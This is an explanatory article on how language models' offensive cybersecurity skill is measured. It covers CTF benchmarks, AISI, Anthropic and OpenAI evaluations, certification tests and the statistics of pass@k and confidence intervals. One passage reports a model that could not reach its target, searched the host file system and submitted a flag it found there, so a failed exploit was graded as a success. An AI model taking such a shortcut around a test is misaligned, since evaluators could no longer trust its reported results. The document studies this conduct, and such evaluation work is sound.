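# Undergraduate-level cybersecurity skill in language models and how it is measured

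## Where the phrase "undergraduate level" comes from and how to read it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including working code. They can also find and exploit weaknesses in software, and since 2023 researchers have measured how well they do so. Some describe a model as "undergraduate level", meaning that it solves security tasks of the kind that teachers and contest organisers set for university students. The phrase has no agreed definition, and evaluators have rarely checked it against the measured performance of actual students.

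The phrase "undergraduate level" comes from two publications. In May 2024, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) reported that several models could complete simple challenges for high-school students but struggled with challenges for university students. In March 2025, *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, described models as "approaching, and in some cases exceeding, undergraduate-level skills in cybersecurity". The leading models have since passed this level by a wide margin. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run.

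### AISI's test of April 2024

AISI tested five models that were already publicly available. It identified them only by colour and declined to say which companies' models they were, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Readers therefore know the date of the verdict but not which models it covers, and nobody outside the institute can repeat the test on the same five.

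The cybersecurity part consisted of capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), puzzles in which the solver recovers a hidden string called the flag. AISI used 105 challenges: 83 from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's contest for high-school students; 12 from CSAW, New York University's contest for university students; and 10 that experts wrote privately for the test. Each model had three attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as a solve.

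The most capable models solved more than half of the picoCTF set. On the CSAW set, they could sometimes reverse engineer a file (work out what a program does without its source code), but they made no progress on any other type of problem. Cryptography was the hardest category overall.

AISI used the ten private challenges to check for contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. Both contests are public, so a model may have read solutions to them. Models did about as well on the private challenges, and AISI concluded that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the results. Because there were only ten private challenges and AISI does not state how difficult they were, this is evidence against wholesale memorisation but does not rule out a smaller effect. AISI also cautioned that the public challenges are teaching material and may not cover the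 areas of security that matter most.

AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) dates these tests to April 2024, and Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported the findings on 20 May of that year. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) instead date an AISI evaluation on public school and university challenge sets to February 2026. Their passage probably combines two evaluations, because it describes the best models solving close to all of the medium-to-hard challenges, which does not fit the 2024 results.

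### Anthropic's verdict of March 2025

Anthropic wrote that Claude had improved in one year from the level of a high schooler to the level of an undergraduate. Its first piece of evidence was that successive Claude models went from solving less than a quarter of the challenges in InterCode-CTF, a public set, to solving nearly all of them. The set's 100 tasks come from picoCTF (*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, 2026), the same high-school contest that AISI used. A near-perfect score is good evidence that a model is above high-school level, but it doesn't show how far above.

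The second piece of evidence was Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four competitions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's newest model at the time, solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts. A year earlier the company's best model had solved about 5 per cent. Anthropic also wrote new challenges, to make sure they were not in the models' training data, and said the results confirmed the improvement. The post does not name a set of university-level challenges, and "undergraduate" appears to be Anthropic's summary of all these results.

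Anthropic acknowledged that Claude still lagged behind human experts and struggled in particular with reverse engineering compiled programs to find hidden flaws and with exploring and attacking a network of machines. Claude could complete attacks on larger simulated networks when it used purpose-built attack software from a joint project with Carnegie Mellon, but not without it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four reverse-engineering challenges and none of four network challenges, according to its system card, the technical report in which Anthropic documents the model's tests. One success in thirty attempts would have counted as solving a challenge. Anthropic called the model's reverse-engineering ability "severely limited". AISI had found the opposite pattern a year earlier, when reverse engineering was the only category in which models had any success on the university set. This is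 probably because reverse-engineering tasks vary widely in difficulty. Anthropic's four challenges came from recent competitions and required finding and exploiting a flaw in a compiled program, while an easy reverse-engineering task may require only careful reading of a short script. A label such as "undergraduate" can therefore cover tasks of very different difficulty.

### Agents, scaffolds and the kinds of challenge

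A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Most CTF challenges contain a deliberate vulnerability that players exploit to get the flag.

Organisers sort challenges into categories. Web challenges involve flaws in websites and the programs that serve them. In cryptography challenges, the solver recovers information protected by a weak or badly applied encryption scheme. In reverse engineering, the solver studies a finished program to learn how it works. Binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", requires finding a flaw in a compiled program, often one running on a remote server, and using it to gain access. Forensics challenges give the solver a damaged file or a recording of network traffic to search for hidden information.

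A language model on its own can only read and write text. To attempt these challenges, it works as an agent, running commands and reading the results until it finishes or uses up its budget. Software called a scaffold gives the model its tools and instructions and records what has happened so far. AISI's scaffold offered a Python interpreter, a command line and a way to edit files. For the harder challenges, AISI used a second scaffold with specialised software, following *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

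Setting up such a test takes many small decisions, as Shao and colleagues show. Their agent could run commands in an isolated Linux environment, create files, turn compiled programs back into readable code, check a candidate flag and give up. They added the last option because the model would otherwise keep producing messages that it could make no progress, at a cost. They withheld the tools for reading compiled programs in categories that did not need them, since the model would try to use them on ordinary Python scripts. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag, gave up, filled the model's context window or reached 30 rounds.

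Macaulay and colleagues compared results from three public benchmarks and concluded that, in each, putting a model in an agent scaffold changed its score more than moving to the next generation of models did. If they are right, a model's score always partly reflects the work of the engineers who built the software around it. Evaluators call this work elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of.

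A toy challenge shows the whole sequence. Suppose that the task text reads: "The harbour master moved every letter of this note the same number of places along the alphabet. Recover the note." The instructions add that flags have the form flag{...}, and there is one file, which contains this line:

`iodj{txlhw_kduerxu}`

The agent lists the files, prints the line and infers that the four letters before the bracket, "iodj", are "flag" with each letter moved three places forward in the alphabet. It writes a short script that moves every letter back by three and runs it to get `flag{quiet_harbour}`. It submits this string, which the grading program compares with the stored answer and scores 1. An agent that decoded the cipher correctly but submitted the flag with the American spelling "harbor" would score 0.

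Real beginner challenges are not much harder. One that Shao and colleagues gave to their models, called "Baby's First", is worth 25 points and requires the solver to read a single Python file and find the flag.

Evaluators like the CTF format because grading needs no judgement. *AgentLSD* (2026), a study of how security agents behave when a task contains deceptive material, contrasts it with open-ended security analysis, where success may depend on partial findings or the style of a report. It also calls CTFs an imperfect model of real security work, because the flags are artificial and the challenges are puzzles rather than problems from systems in use.

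A correct flag also proves only that the agent obtained the string. During Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble reaching the server it was supposed to attack, reasoned that the server was probably running on the same machine, searched the whole file system and found the flag in plain text. It then kept trying to make its exploit work, failed, and submitted the flag it already had. An automatic grader alone would have recorded this as a success in binary exploitation. Anthropic read some of the transcripts to catch such cases.

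### How attempts become a score

A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent may solve a challenge on one attempt and fail on the next. A score therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to run the agent five times and see whether any run succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, pointed out that the result of such a calculation can vary a great deal from one trial to another. They proposed making a larger number of runs, n, counting the successes, c, and calculating

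pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula imagines that someone picks k of the n recorded runs at random. The fraction is the chance that the picked runs are all failures, and one minus that chance is the probability of at least one success. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator averages the result over all the tasks.

An agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs has a pass@1 of 30 per cent. The same ten runs give a pass@5 of about 92 per cent, which is the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252.

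Treating the 30 per cent as the true success rate gives a chance of at least one success in five attempts of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Chen and colleagues show that this method gives results that are too low on average, because an underestimate of the success rate lowers the result more than an equal overestimate raises it.

The effect of k is large in practice too. Codex, Chen and colleagues' programming model, solved 28.8 per cent of their test problems with one attempt at each and 70.2 per cent with a hundred. They describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. In a CTF, the flag checker serves as the oracle, and a failed attempt usually carries no penalty. Against a live system, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so pass@1 is often more relevant.

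AISI and Anthropic used different values of k. AISI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts. This is pass@3 estimated from only three runs, so each challenge scores either 0 or 1. Anthropic allowed five attempts in its headline figure for Cybench and thirty for most of its own challenges. The two verdicts are therefore not directly comparable, even apart from the difference in tasks.

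Even for a single model, the reported figures can differ between sources. Anthropic's post says Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of Cybench, while the system card says it solved 15 of 34 challenges (44 per cent) at least once. The second figure is probably higher because the model had more attempts. In the system card's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only one more challenge than the preceding model, an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 14. The post, which compares models at a fixed number of attempts, shows a clear improvement over earlier models.

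### What twelve challenges can establish

AISI's statement about university-level problems rests largely on 12 challenges. The published text gives no exact count of how many the best model solved. If it solved one, for example, the observed rate would be 8.3 per cent, but with so few challenges the true rate might differ considerably from that figure.

The textbook method calculates a 95 per cent range by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. For 1 success in 12, it gives a range from −7 to 24 per cent, although a success rate cannot be negative. For 0 successes in 12, it gives a range of zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the method by simulation. They drew true success rates at random, generated artificial results for tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the range contained the true rate.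 A 95 per cent range should contain it 95 per cent of the time. The textbook method's range did so 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests.

For a single model and a simple pass-or-fail test, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. With an observed rate p, n tasks and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

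( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 1 success in 12, the interval runs from about 1.5 to 35 per cent. The model could therefore fail at practically everything in the university set or solve a third of it, which is also the share of Cybench that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved when Anthropic spoke of undergraduate level. For 0 successes in 12, the interval still reaches 24 per cent. The interval is narrower for the school set, where 42 solved out of 83, the smallest count that is "more than half", gives a range from 40 to 61 per cent.

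The counts in Anthropic's system card are even smaller when split by category. The table shows how many of Anthropic's own challenges Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved at least once in thirty attempts, with a Wilson interval for each count.

| Category | Solved | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 7 of 8 | 53% to 98% |
| Cryptography | 3 of 4 | 30% to 95% |
| Binary exploitation | 5 of 13 | 18% to 64% |
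| Reverse engineering | 0 of 4 | 0% to 49% |
| Network | 0 of 4 | 0% to 49% |

The difference between web and reverse engineering is barely large enough to be meaningful given this uncertainty, and most of the other differences are too small. A model that solves zero out of four challenges in a category could still be capable of solving nearly half of all such challenges.

These intervals also rest on the assumption that the challenges were drawn at random from a larger pool of similar ones. In practice someone selected them, and challenges from the same contest or category tend to resemble one another. Twelve related challenges provide less information than twelve independent ones, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the formula gives.

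### Whose level it is

The labels "high-school level" and "undergraduate level" refer to the students each contest was written for. picoCTF is for high-school students, and CSAW is for university students. Neither AISI nor Anthropic reports giving the challenges to a sample of students, so it is unknown how many of the 83 high-school challenges an ordinary sixteen-year-old would solve, or how many of the 12 university challenges a second-year computer science student would solve.

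A contest's intended audience is a loose guide to the difficulty of its challenges, because a contest needs tasks for its weakest entrants as well as its strongest. "Baby's First", the exercise in reading one Python file, comes from CSAW, so it counts as a challenge for university students. AISI's post does not list its 12 CSAW challenges or indicate how difficult they were relative to the rest of the contest.

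In the biology and chemistry part of the same evaluation, AISI did compare the models with people. It asked the models more than 600 questions and had people with doctorates or relevant work experience answer questions from the same areas, with web search and up to an hour per question. AISI could therefore base its statement that models performed similarly to PhD-level experts on a comparison of their answers. It worded its cybersecurity conclusion in a similar way, but without a human comparison to support it.

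Before AISI ran its test, Shao and colleagues had compared six models with human entrants on 26 CSAW challenges. They report in their abstract that the models outperformed the average participant, but in their list of findings that ChatGPT performed about as well as an average team. These results need not contradict AISI's finding that models struggled with CSAW. If the average team in a qualifying round solves only a few challenges, a model can match it and still fail most of the set. A phrase like "undergraduate level" does not make clear whether the speaker means the share of tasks solved or the rank among human entrants.

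Comparing models with students also assumes that a solved challenge means the same thing for both. Macaulay and colleagues, who run a university competition programme, say that a student who works through a challenge by hand learns a whole class of flaw and can later recognise it in other products. Solving a challenge is therefore fair evidence of broader ability in a person. They also report that models are most reliable on the common types of binary-exploitation challenge, for which many written solutions exist, and that a model can give a wrong answer with full confidence where an experienced player would notice the mistake. A model and a student with identical scores on the 12 CSAW challenges could therefore perform quite differently on a new challenge that nobody had written about.

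## Written tests of security knowledge

The simplest way to test a model's security skill is to ask it questions with known answers, which requires no simulated servers or agent. Researchers have taken the questions from multiple-choice sets made for testing language models, practice questions for professional certificates, and university coursework. By mid-2024 leading models were passing such tests, although in spring 2024 AISI had found that models struggled with practical challenges for university students.

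### Multiple-choice sets

The table shows how GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored on four question sets. The scores come from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates* by Keppler, Kunz and colleagues. The first set is part of MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects.

| Question set | Questions | Written by | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
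| MMLU, computer security | 100 | Experts | 86% |
| SecEval | 2,126 | GPT-4 | 79% |
| SecQA | 210 | GPT-4, from a textbook | 98% |
| CyberMetric | 10,000 | GPT-3.5, from reference texts, with human checks | 88.5% |

Language models wrote three of the four sets. Using models makes large sets easier to produce, but a model can write a plausible question and put a wrong answer in the key. GPT-4 wrote the SecEval questions from textbooks and official documentation, yet it got about a fifth of them wrong. Either it could not recall the material without the source, or some answers in the key are wrong.

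Multiple-choice tests can be graded automatically, but guessing inflates the scores. If a model can answer a share s of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its score is s + (1 − s)/m on average, where m is the number of options per question. With four options, a score of 80 per cent therefore corresponds to being able to answer about 73 per cent of the questions without guessing.

Some questions have several correct options. Most evaluators give a point only for the exact set, while Keppler and colleagues also calculated a partial score, max(0, C/T − W/T), where T is the number of correct options, C the number of correct options the model chose and W the number of wrong ones it chose. A model that chooses one of two correct options and no wrong ones gets half a point under this rule and nothing under the strict one. For short written answers, *SecBench* (2024) uses another language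 model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare each answer with a standard answer and give it 0 to 10 points.

Measured human scores are rare. For *SECURE* (2024), seven PhD students and seven security professionals answered 75 of the test's questions. They averaged between 68 and 78 per cent on its three parts, and the language models scored higher. The students averaged 77.3 per cent and the professionals 72.2 per cent. With seven people in each group, this difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that professionals score better than students on such questions.

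### Professional certificates

Cisco, a maker of network equipment, certifies engineers through exams at associate, professional and expert levels. In July 2023, Tann, Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT 238 practice questions for five of these exams (*Using Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Capture-The-Flag Challenges and Certification Questions*, 2023). Two experts had sorted the questions into factual ones, which require recalling a term or detail, and conceptual ones, which require drawing a conclusion. A conceptual question might involve finding the smallest range that covers four given network addresses.

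Across the five exams, ChatGPT correctly answered 73 per cent of factual questions and 56 per cent of conceptual questions when there was a single correct answer. When there were several correct answers, the two figures were much closer, at 48 and 43 per cent. It scored 61 per cent overall and below 80 per cent, the usual estimate of Cisco's pass mark, on every exam.

Tann and colleagues also tested the chatbots on seven practical CTF exercises. ChatGPT solved six, Google's Bard two and Microsoft's Bing one. A person ran the commands that the chatbot suggested and pasted the results back, so these are scores for a person working with a chatbot and cannot be compared with the scores of agents.

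A year later, the leading models were passing Cisco exams. Keppler and colleagues gave models 100 questions from each of two exams, one at associate and one at professional level, and ran most models five times with the answer options in a different order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o consistently reached 80 per cent on both. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, passed the associate exam in all five runs and the professional exam in one.

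The models' scores depended little on the level of the exam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the professional exam than on the associate one, and Keppler and colleagues could not explain why. In 2023, ChatGPT had answered 68 per cent of the single-answer questions correctly at associate level and 73 per cent at expert level. Each exam assumes that a person already knows the material from the level below, but a model may have been trained on as much text about advanced topics as about basic ones. This is a reason to be cautious about describing a model's skill with labels taken from human qualifications, including "undergraduate".

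The practice questions come from public websites, so models may have been trained on them. Keppler and colleagues looked for signs of such training on the older MMLU questions, which are even more widely available. Qwen 2, Mistral Large 2 and especially Phi-3 did markedly better on MMLU than on the Cisco exams, possibly because they had been trained on the MMLU questions.

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) provides the most recent certification results. It tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cisco questions and three more specialised sets. Two of these cover products and training from the security company Fortinet, and the third covers ISA/IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. The top models passed the Cisco set, and many models passed the set on general concepts of industrial security. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the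 set on the formal standards, with 81 per cent. No model passed the questions on configuring Fortinet's products, where the best score was 62.4 per cent. The models did better on material that many websites explain than on material found mainly in one company's manuals.

*CyberCertBench* calls 80 per cent a human expert baseline, but this is only an approximate pass mark, and no group of people took the test. The questions also differ from those in the real exams, partly because users of practice sites tend to share questions they found difficult or surprising. The researchers also removed questions with images and drag-and-drop tasks, so practical configuration tasks are rare. Many of the remaining questions are easy even for very small models. When the researchers removed every question that at least two of three such models answered correctly, they lost about half of the certification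 questions.

### University coursework

Marks from real security courses would be the most direct evidence for calling a model's skill undergraduate-level, but few researchers have collected them. Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) came close in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, which used 68 quiz questions from an introductory software security course and 12 project tasks from a graduate course. They added multiple-choice questions, samples of vulnerable code and 26 flawed web applications. They arranged all the material by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research with six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating.

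At the recall level, the lowest on the scale, five models answered between 70 and 89 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly on a single attempt, although the researchers had reworded the questions to make memorised answers less useful. The models also did well at understanding and applying knowledge, but their performance fell substantially when they had to evaluate the security of a whole application or design a secure system. This suggests that models acquire recall before the other skills a degree teaches. All five were small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-5-Mini and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, so the results do not show where the strongest models of 2025 would have failed.

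In a UK case study, *Generative AI Misuse Potential in Cyber Security Education*, Shepherd (2025) estimated how easily students on a security master's programme could pass off a model's work as their own. The study did not test how well models perform on the degree. Shepherd gave each assessment an exposure score from 0 to 5 according to its format and whether anyone supervises it, then weighted the scores by their share of the grade. The dissertation module, for example, consists of an interim report (5 per cent of the grade, exposure 5), an oral exam (20 per cent, exposure 0) and a project (75 per cent, exposure 5), so its score is 0.05 × 5 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.0. The whole programme scored a little over 3.

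The study did not test a model on any of these assessments. An invigilated written exam scores 0 because students cannot consult a model during it, even though a model might do very well on the questions. The scores are therefore useful for deciding how universities should set assessments, but they don't show what mark a model would receive. The closest evidence is an experiment that Shepherd cites, in which 15 academic staff graded students' work alongside ChatGPT's and gave similar grades to both.

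Pass marks also vary, so the statement that a model "passed a security exam" means little unless the pass mark is given. *Performance of Large Language Models in a Computer Science Degree Program* (2023) tested six models on modules from a general computer science degree, where the usual pass mark was 50 per cent. ChatGPT's 61 per cent on the Cisco questions would meet that mark but not Cisco's.

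For students, too, a good written grade may no longer show practical skill. The Open University's teaching research centre, eSTEeM, plans to test this in a penetration-testing module, where students learn to attack systems with the owner's permission. According to *Mitigating Generative AI Exploitation Through Isolated Practical Assessment*, the researchers will compare each student's grades on written assignments with their grades in an isolated practical environment. They expect AI tools to inflate only the written grades.

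### Knowing a technique and applying it

In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much worse models are at coming up with a technique than at recognising it. They had GPT-4 extract technical points from 1,084 write-ups, in which contest players explain how they solved a challenge. The resulting test, CTFKnow, has 3,992 questions covering 1,996 points. Each point has a multiple-choice question and an open question with the same wording but no options. A second language model filtered out faulty material. The researchers then checked 323 items by hand and found slight inaccuracies in two.

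GPT-4 Turbo graded the open-ended answers in CTFKnow. An answer counted as correct only if it would achieve the same effect as the reference answer without changes. Five undergraduate-level CTF players also answered a sample of the questions, which makes CTFKnow one of the few tests that compare models with people at that level.

| | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% |
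| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 36.8% |
| Five undergraduate-level players | 63.3% | 32.7% |

Guessing explains little of the drop. If every question has four options, GPT-4o's 87.8 per cent corresponds to knowing about 84 per cent of the answers. Ji and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but are poor at matching it to a situation. But the students' scores also fell by about half, so much of the drop may come from the difficulty of open questions and the strict marking. Open questions do separate some models that are level on multiple choice, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are 15 points apart on the open questions.

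GPT-4o beat the students in both columns, but the conditions favoured it. The students had 120 minutes for 120 questions and could not look things up, as they could in a real contest. The models had trained on large parts of the web, possibly including the write-ups.

Carrying out an attack takes more than answering open questions. In earlier studies that Ji and colleagues reviewed, models solved no more than 30 per cent of actual challenges, even simple ones. The logs show that agents sometimes failed because they lacked software libraries and could not install them, or because they wrote a complete script and then failed to correct its errors. In one challenge, the agent identified that it had to factorise a large number, but used slow algorithms until time ran out instead of looking the number up in an online database.

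Some of these failures were due to the scaffold. When Ji and colleagues gave their agent better tools and a searchable collection of CTF knowledge, it solved 73 of 100 InterCode-CTF tasks, up from 39. Models' strengths also differ between written and practical tests. On CTFKnow's multiple-choice questions, the models were generally best at reverse engineering and worst at web security, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on Anthropic's practical challenges. The models and tasks were different and the numbers small, but a good written score in a category evidently does not guarantee practical success in it.

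### Written and practical scores for the same models

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran written and practical tests, and four models have scores on both. They work for Alias Robotics, and the comparison includes the company's own models, alias0 and alias1. The practical scores are based on one attempt at each challenge.

| Model | CyberMetric (written) | SecEval (written) | Basic CTFs | Cybench |
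|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 67% | 31% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 67% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 58% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 45% | 10% |

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that models excel at knowledge and fail at execution. The size of the gap depends on which tests are compared. For GPT-5, it is 59 points between CyberMetric and Cybench, but only 10 points between SecEval and a set of exercises on simulated networks, where GPT-5 scored 60 per cent. Scores on multiple-choice questions and hacking challenges have no common scale, so the difference between them has no fixed meaning.

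The four models' CyberMetric scores lie within two points of one another, while the best Cybench score is three times the worst. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on both written tests but solves about a third as many Cybench challenges. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and very weak models presumably do badly on both kinds of test. But among models that already know the material, these written scores give almost no indication of which ones can apply it to a task.

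Newer models have closed much of the gap between written and practical scores by getting better at practical tasks. The OpenAI models that broke into AISI's simulated company network in 2026 are far more capable than any in the table. Written scores had little room to rise by then, since Keppler and colleagues found leading models at or near 100 per cent on the MMLU security questions and on a short version of CyberMetric. Written and practical scores can also move in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the industrial standards and on the average of the certification sets, but its 46 per cent on Cybench was the highest score in CAIBench.

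## Capture-the-flag benchmarks from school to professional level

Most evidence about models' practical hacking skill comes from CTF challenges that researchers have packaged for agents to attempt automatically. Three public sets can be informally ranked by level. InterCode-CTF draws on the high-school contest picoCTF, NYU CTF Bench on the university contest CSAW, and Cybench on four contests that it describes as professional-level. The sets were not designed as a single scale, and researchers tested different models on them, with different agents and numbers of attempts, so the early scores in the table are only roughly comparable.

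| Benchmark | Contests | Challenges | Measure of difficulty | Early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | picoCTF | 100 | Organisers' points | Under 25% (Claude, 2024) |
| NYU CTF Bench | CSAW | 200 | Organisers' points | 5% (GPT-4, five attempts) |
| Cybench | HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier, HKCert | 40 | Time of the first human team to solve the task | 17.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt) |

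### School and university challenges

InterCode-CTF tasks are short, taking the benchmark's creators an average of 3.5 minutes each to solve, according to *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). By March 2025, Claude solved nearly all of them, and the benchmark could no longer distinguish between the leading models.

The university set is larger and more varied. For *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) collected 568 CSAW challenges and confirmed by hand that 200 still worked. These date from 2017 to 2023, with 125 from qualifying rounds and 75 from finals. Each is worth 1 to 500 points, depending on how hard its author expected it to be. More than 3,000 people enter CSAW's preliminary round. "University-level" describes the contest's main audience, but professionals can also enter.

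The agent works in a Linux container with security tools, and each vulnerable server runs in its own container. The model sees the files that contestants saw but cannot read the record containing the correct flag. It receives no hints or partial credit. Shao and colleagues ran each model five times on every challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one run succeeded. They report percentages by category, which correspond to the following numbers of solved challenges.

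| Category | Challenges | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 52 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Reverse engineering | 51 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Binary exploitation | 39 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Miscellaneous | 24 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Web | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forensics | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Two open-weight models, Mixtral and Llama 3, solved no challenges. All their failures were wrong answers, whereas the other three models often gave up or ran out of rounds. Mixtral and Llama 3 had no built-in way to call tools, so the scaffold had to translate their requests. Their scores of zero may therefore partly reflect difficulty using the agent software.

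Even with five attempts at each challenge, the best model of early 2024 failed 19 out of 20 challenges. These results fit AISI's finding from the same spring that models struggled with university challenges, and they come from 200 tasks, compared with only 12 in AISI's test.

### Cybench and the professional level

Zhang and colleagues wanted a harder test with a more objective measure of difficulty. They chose 40 tasks from contests held from 2022 to 2024 and recorded how long the first human team took to solve each one. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The tasks cover the same six categories as NYU CTF Bench.

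First solve time is based on how teams actually performed, while contest points are a prediction of a task's difficulty. But it reflects only the fastest team, and a typical student could need far longer on a task that the first team finished in ten minutes. The times also depend on which teams entered each contest and the order in which they attempted the challenges. Zhang and colleagues warn that times from different contests are difficult to compare.

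The agent works in Kali Linux, a version of Linux with security tools, and reaches the vulnerable servers over a network. If it receives a copy of a server's files, the copy contains a dummy flag in place of the real one, which is only on the server. At each step the model writes a reflection on the last result, a plan, its reasoning, a log and one command, then receives the command's output. The scaffold keeps only the original instructions and the last three steps in the model's memory and stops an attempt after 15 steps.

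Because early models failed most tasks outright, Zhang and colleagues also divided the tasks into subtasks, each with a question and an answer. In the MOTP task, the solver has to get past a login page that uses one-time passwords. The solver first identifies the file that exposes the account credentials, then answers three questions about the flaw in the password check, and finally gives the flag. In one run, GPT-4o answered four of the five subtasks correctly, including the flag, but failed to identify the file that contained the flaw.

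This design gives three scores. Unguided performance is the share of tasks that the agent solves with no subtasks. Guided performance is the share of tasks in which it finds the flag after working through the subtasks. Subtask performance is the average share of subtask questions that it answers correctly. The GPT-4o run on MOTP scores 1 for guided performance and 4/5 for subtask performance. The next table gives the first results, from a single attempt at each task.

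| Model | Unguided | Guided | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Each task is worth 2.5 points in the first two columns, and many differences between models therefore amount to one or two tasks. First solve time predicted success much more clearly. At least one model solved 73 per cent of the tasks that took the first human team 11 minutes or less, but no model solved any of the slower tasks without guidance.

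The subtask scores show that models often made progress before they failed. OpenAI's o1-preview answered nearly half of the subtask questions but finished only four tasks. Zhang and colleagues think models lacked the insights that take experts time to find. Robust CBC, the task that took experts longest, requires combining several ideas from cryptography. The models could not carry out the attack even when a subtask revealed which type to use.

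NYU CTF Bench draws on university contests and Cybench on professional ones, but the difficulty of their challenges overlaps a great deal. Llama 3 solved none of the 200 university challenges with five attempts at each, yet it solved two of the 40 professional tasks with one attempt at each. The Cybench agent reads commands from ordinary text, which probably suited Llama 3 better. Cybench also contains tasks that a human team solved in two minutes. At the harder end of the university contests, Zhang and colleagues judged that one of the top-rated CSAW challenges was about as hard as a Cybench task with a first solve time of 45 minutes, well beyond anything that models could then solve unaided.

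### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI uses its own selection of more than 100 public CTF challenges, sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional tiers. One in-house cybersecurity expert judged the knowledge and skill each challenge requires. Solutions in the collegiate and professional tiers must also chain at least two exploitation steps and can't be copied from a textbook. OpenAI does not report a second expert's ratings or any test on students, so the "collegiate" label is one specialist's estimate.

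The scores come from OpenAI's system cards. Each model had 12 attempts per challenge.

| Model | Date of card | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 89% | 68% | 59% |
| ChatGPT agent (harder set) | July 2025 | Slightly below o3 and o4-mini | Slightly above o3 and o4-mini | Slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
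| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Not reported | Second to o3 | Not stated in figures |

On the collegiate tier, the top score among OpenAI's small reasoning models rose from 21 to 55 per cent in about three months. OpenAI attributes the gains reported in its April card to better tool use and the models' ability to use long attempts, and does not mention greater security knowledge. Anthropic published its "undergraduate" verdict on Claude in March, between the two OpenAI cards.

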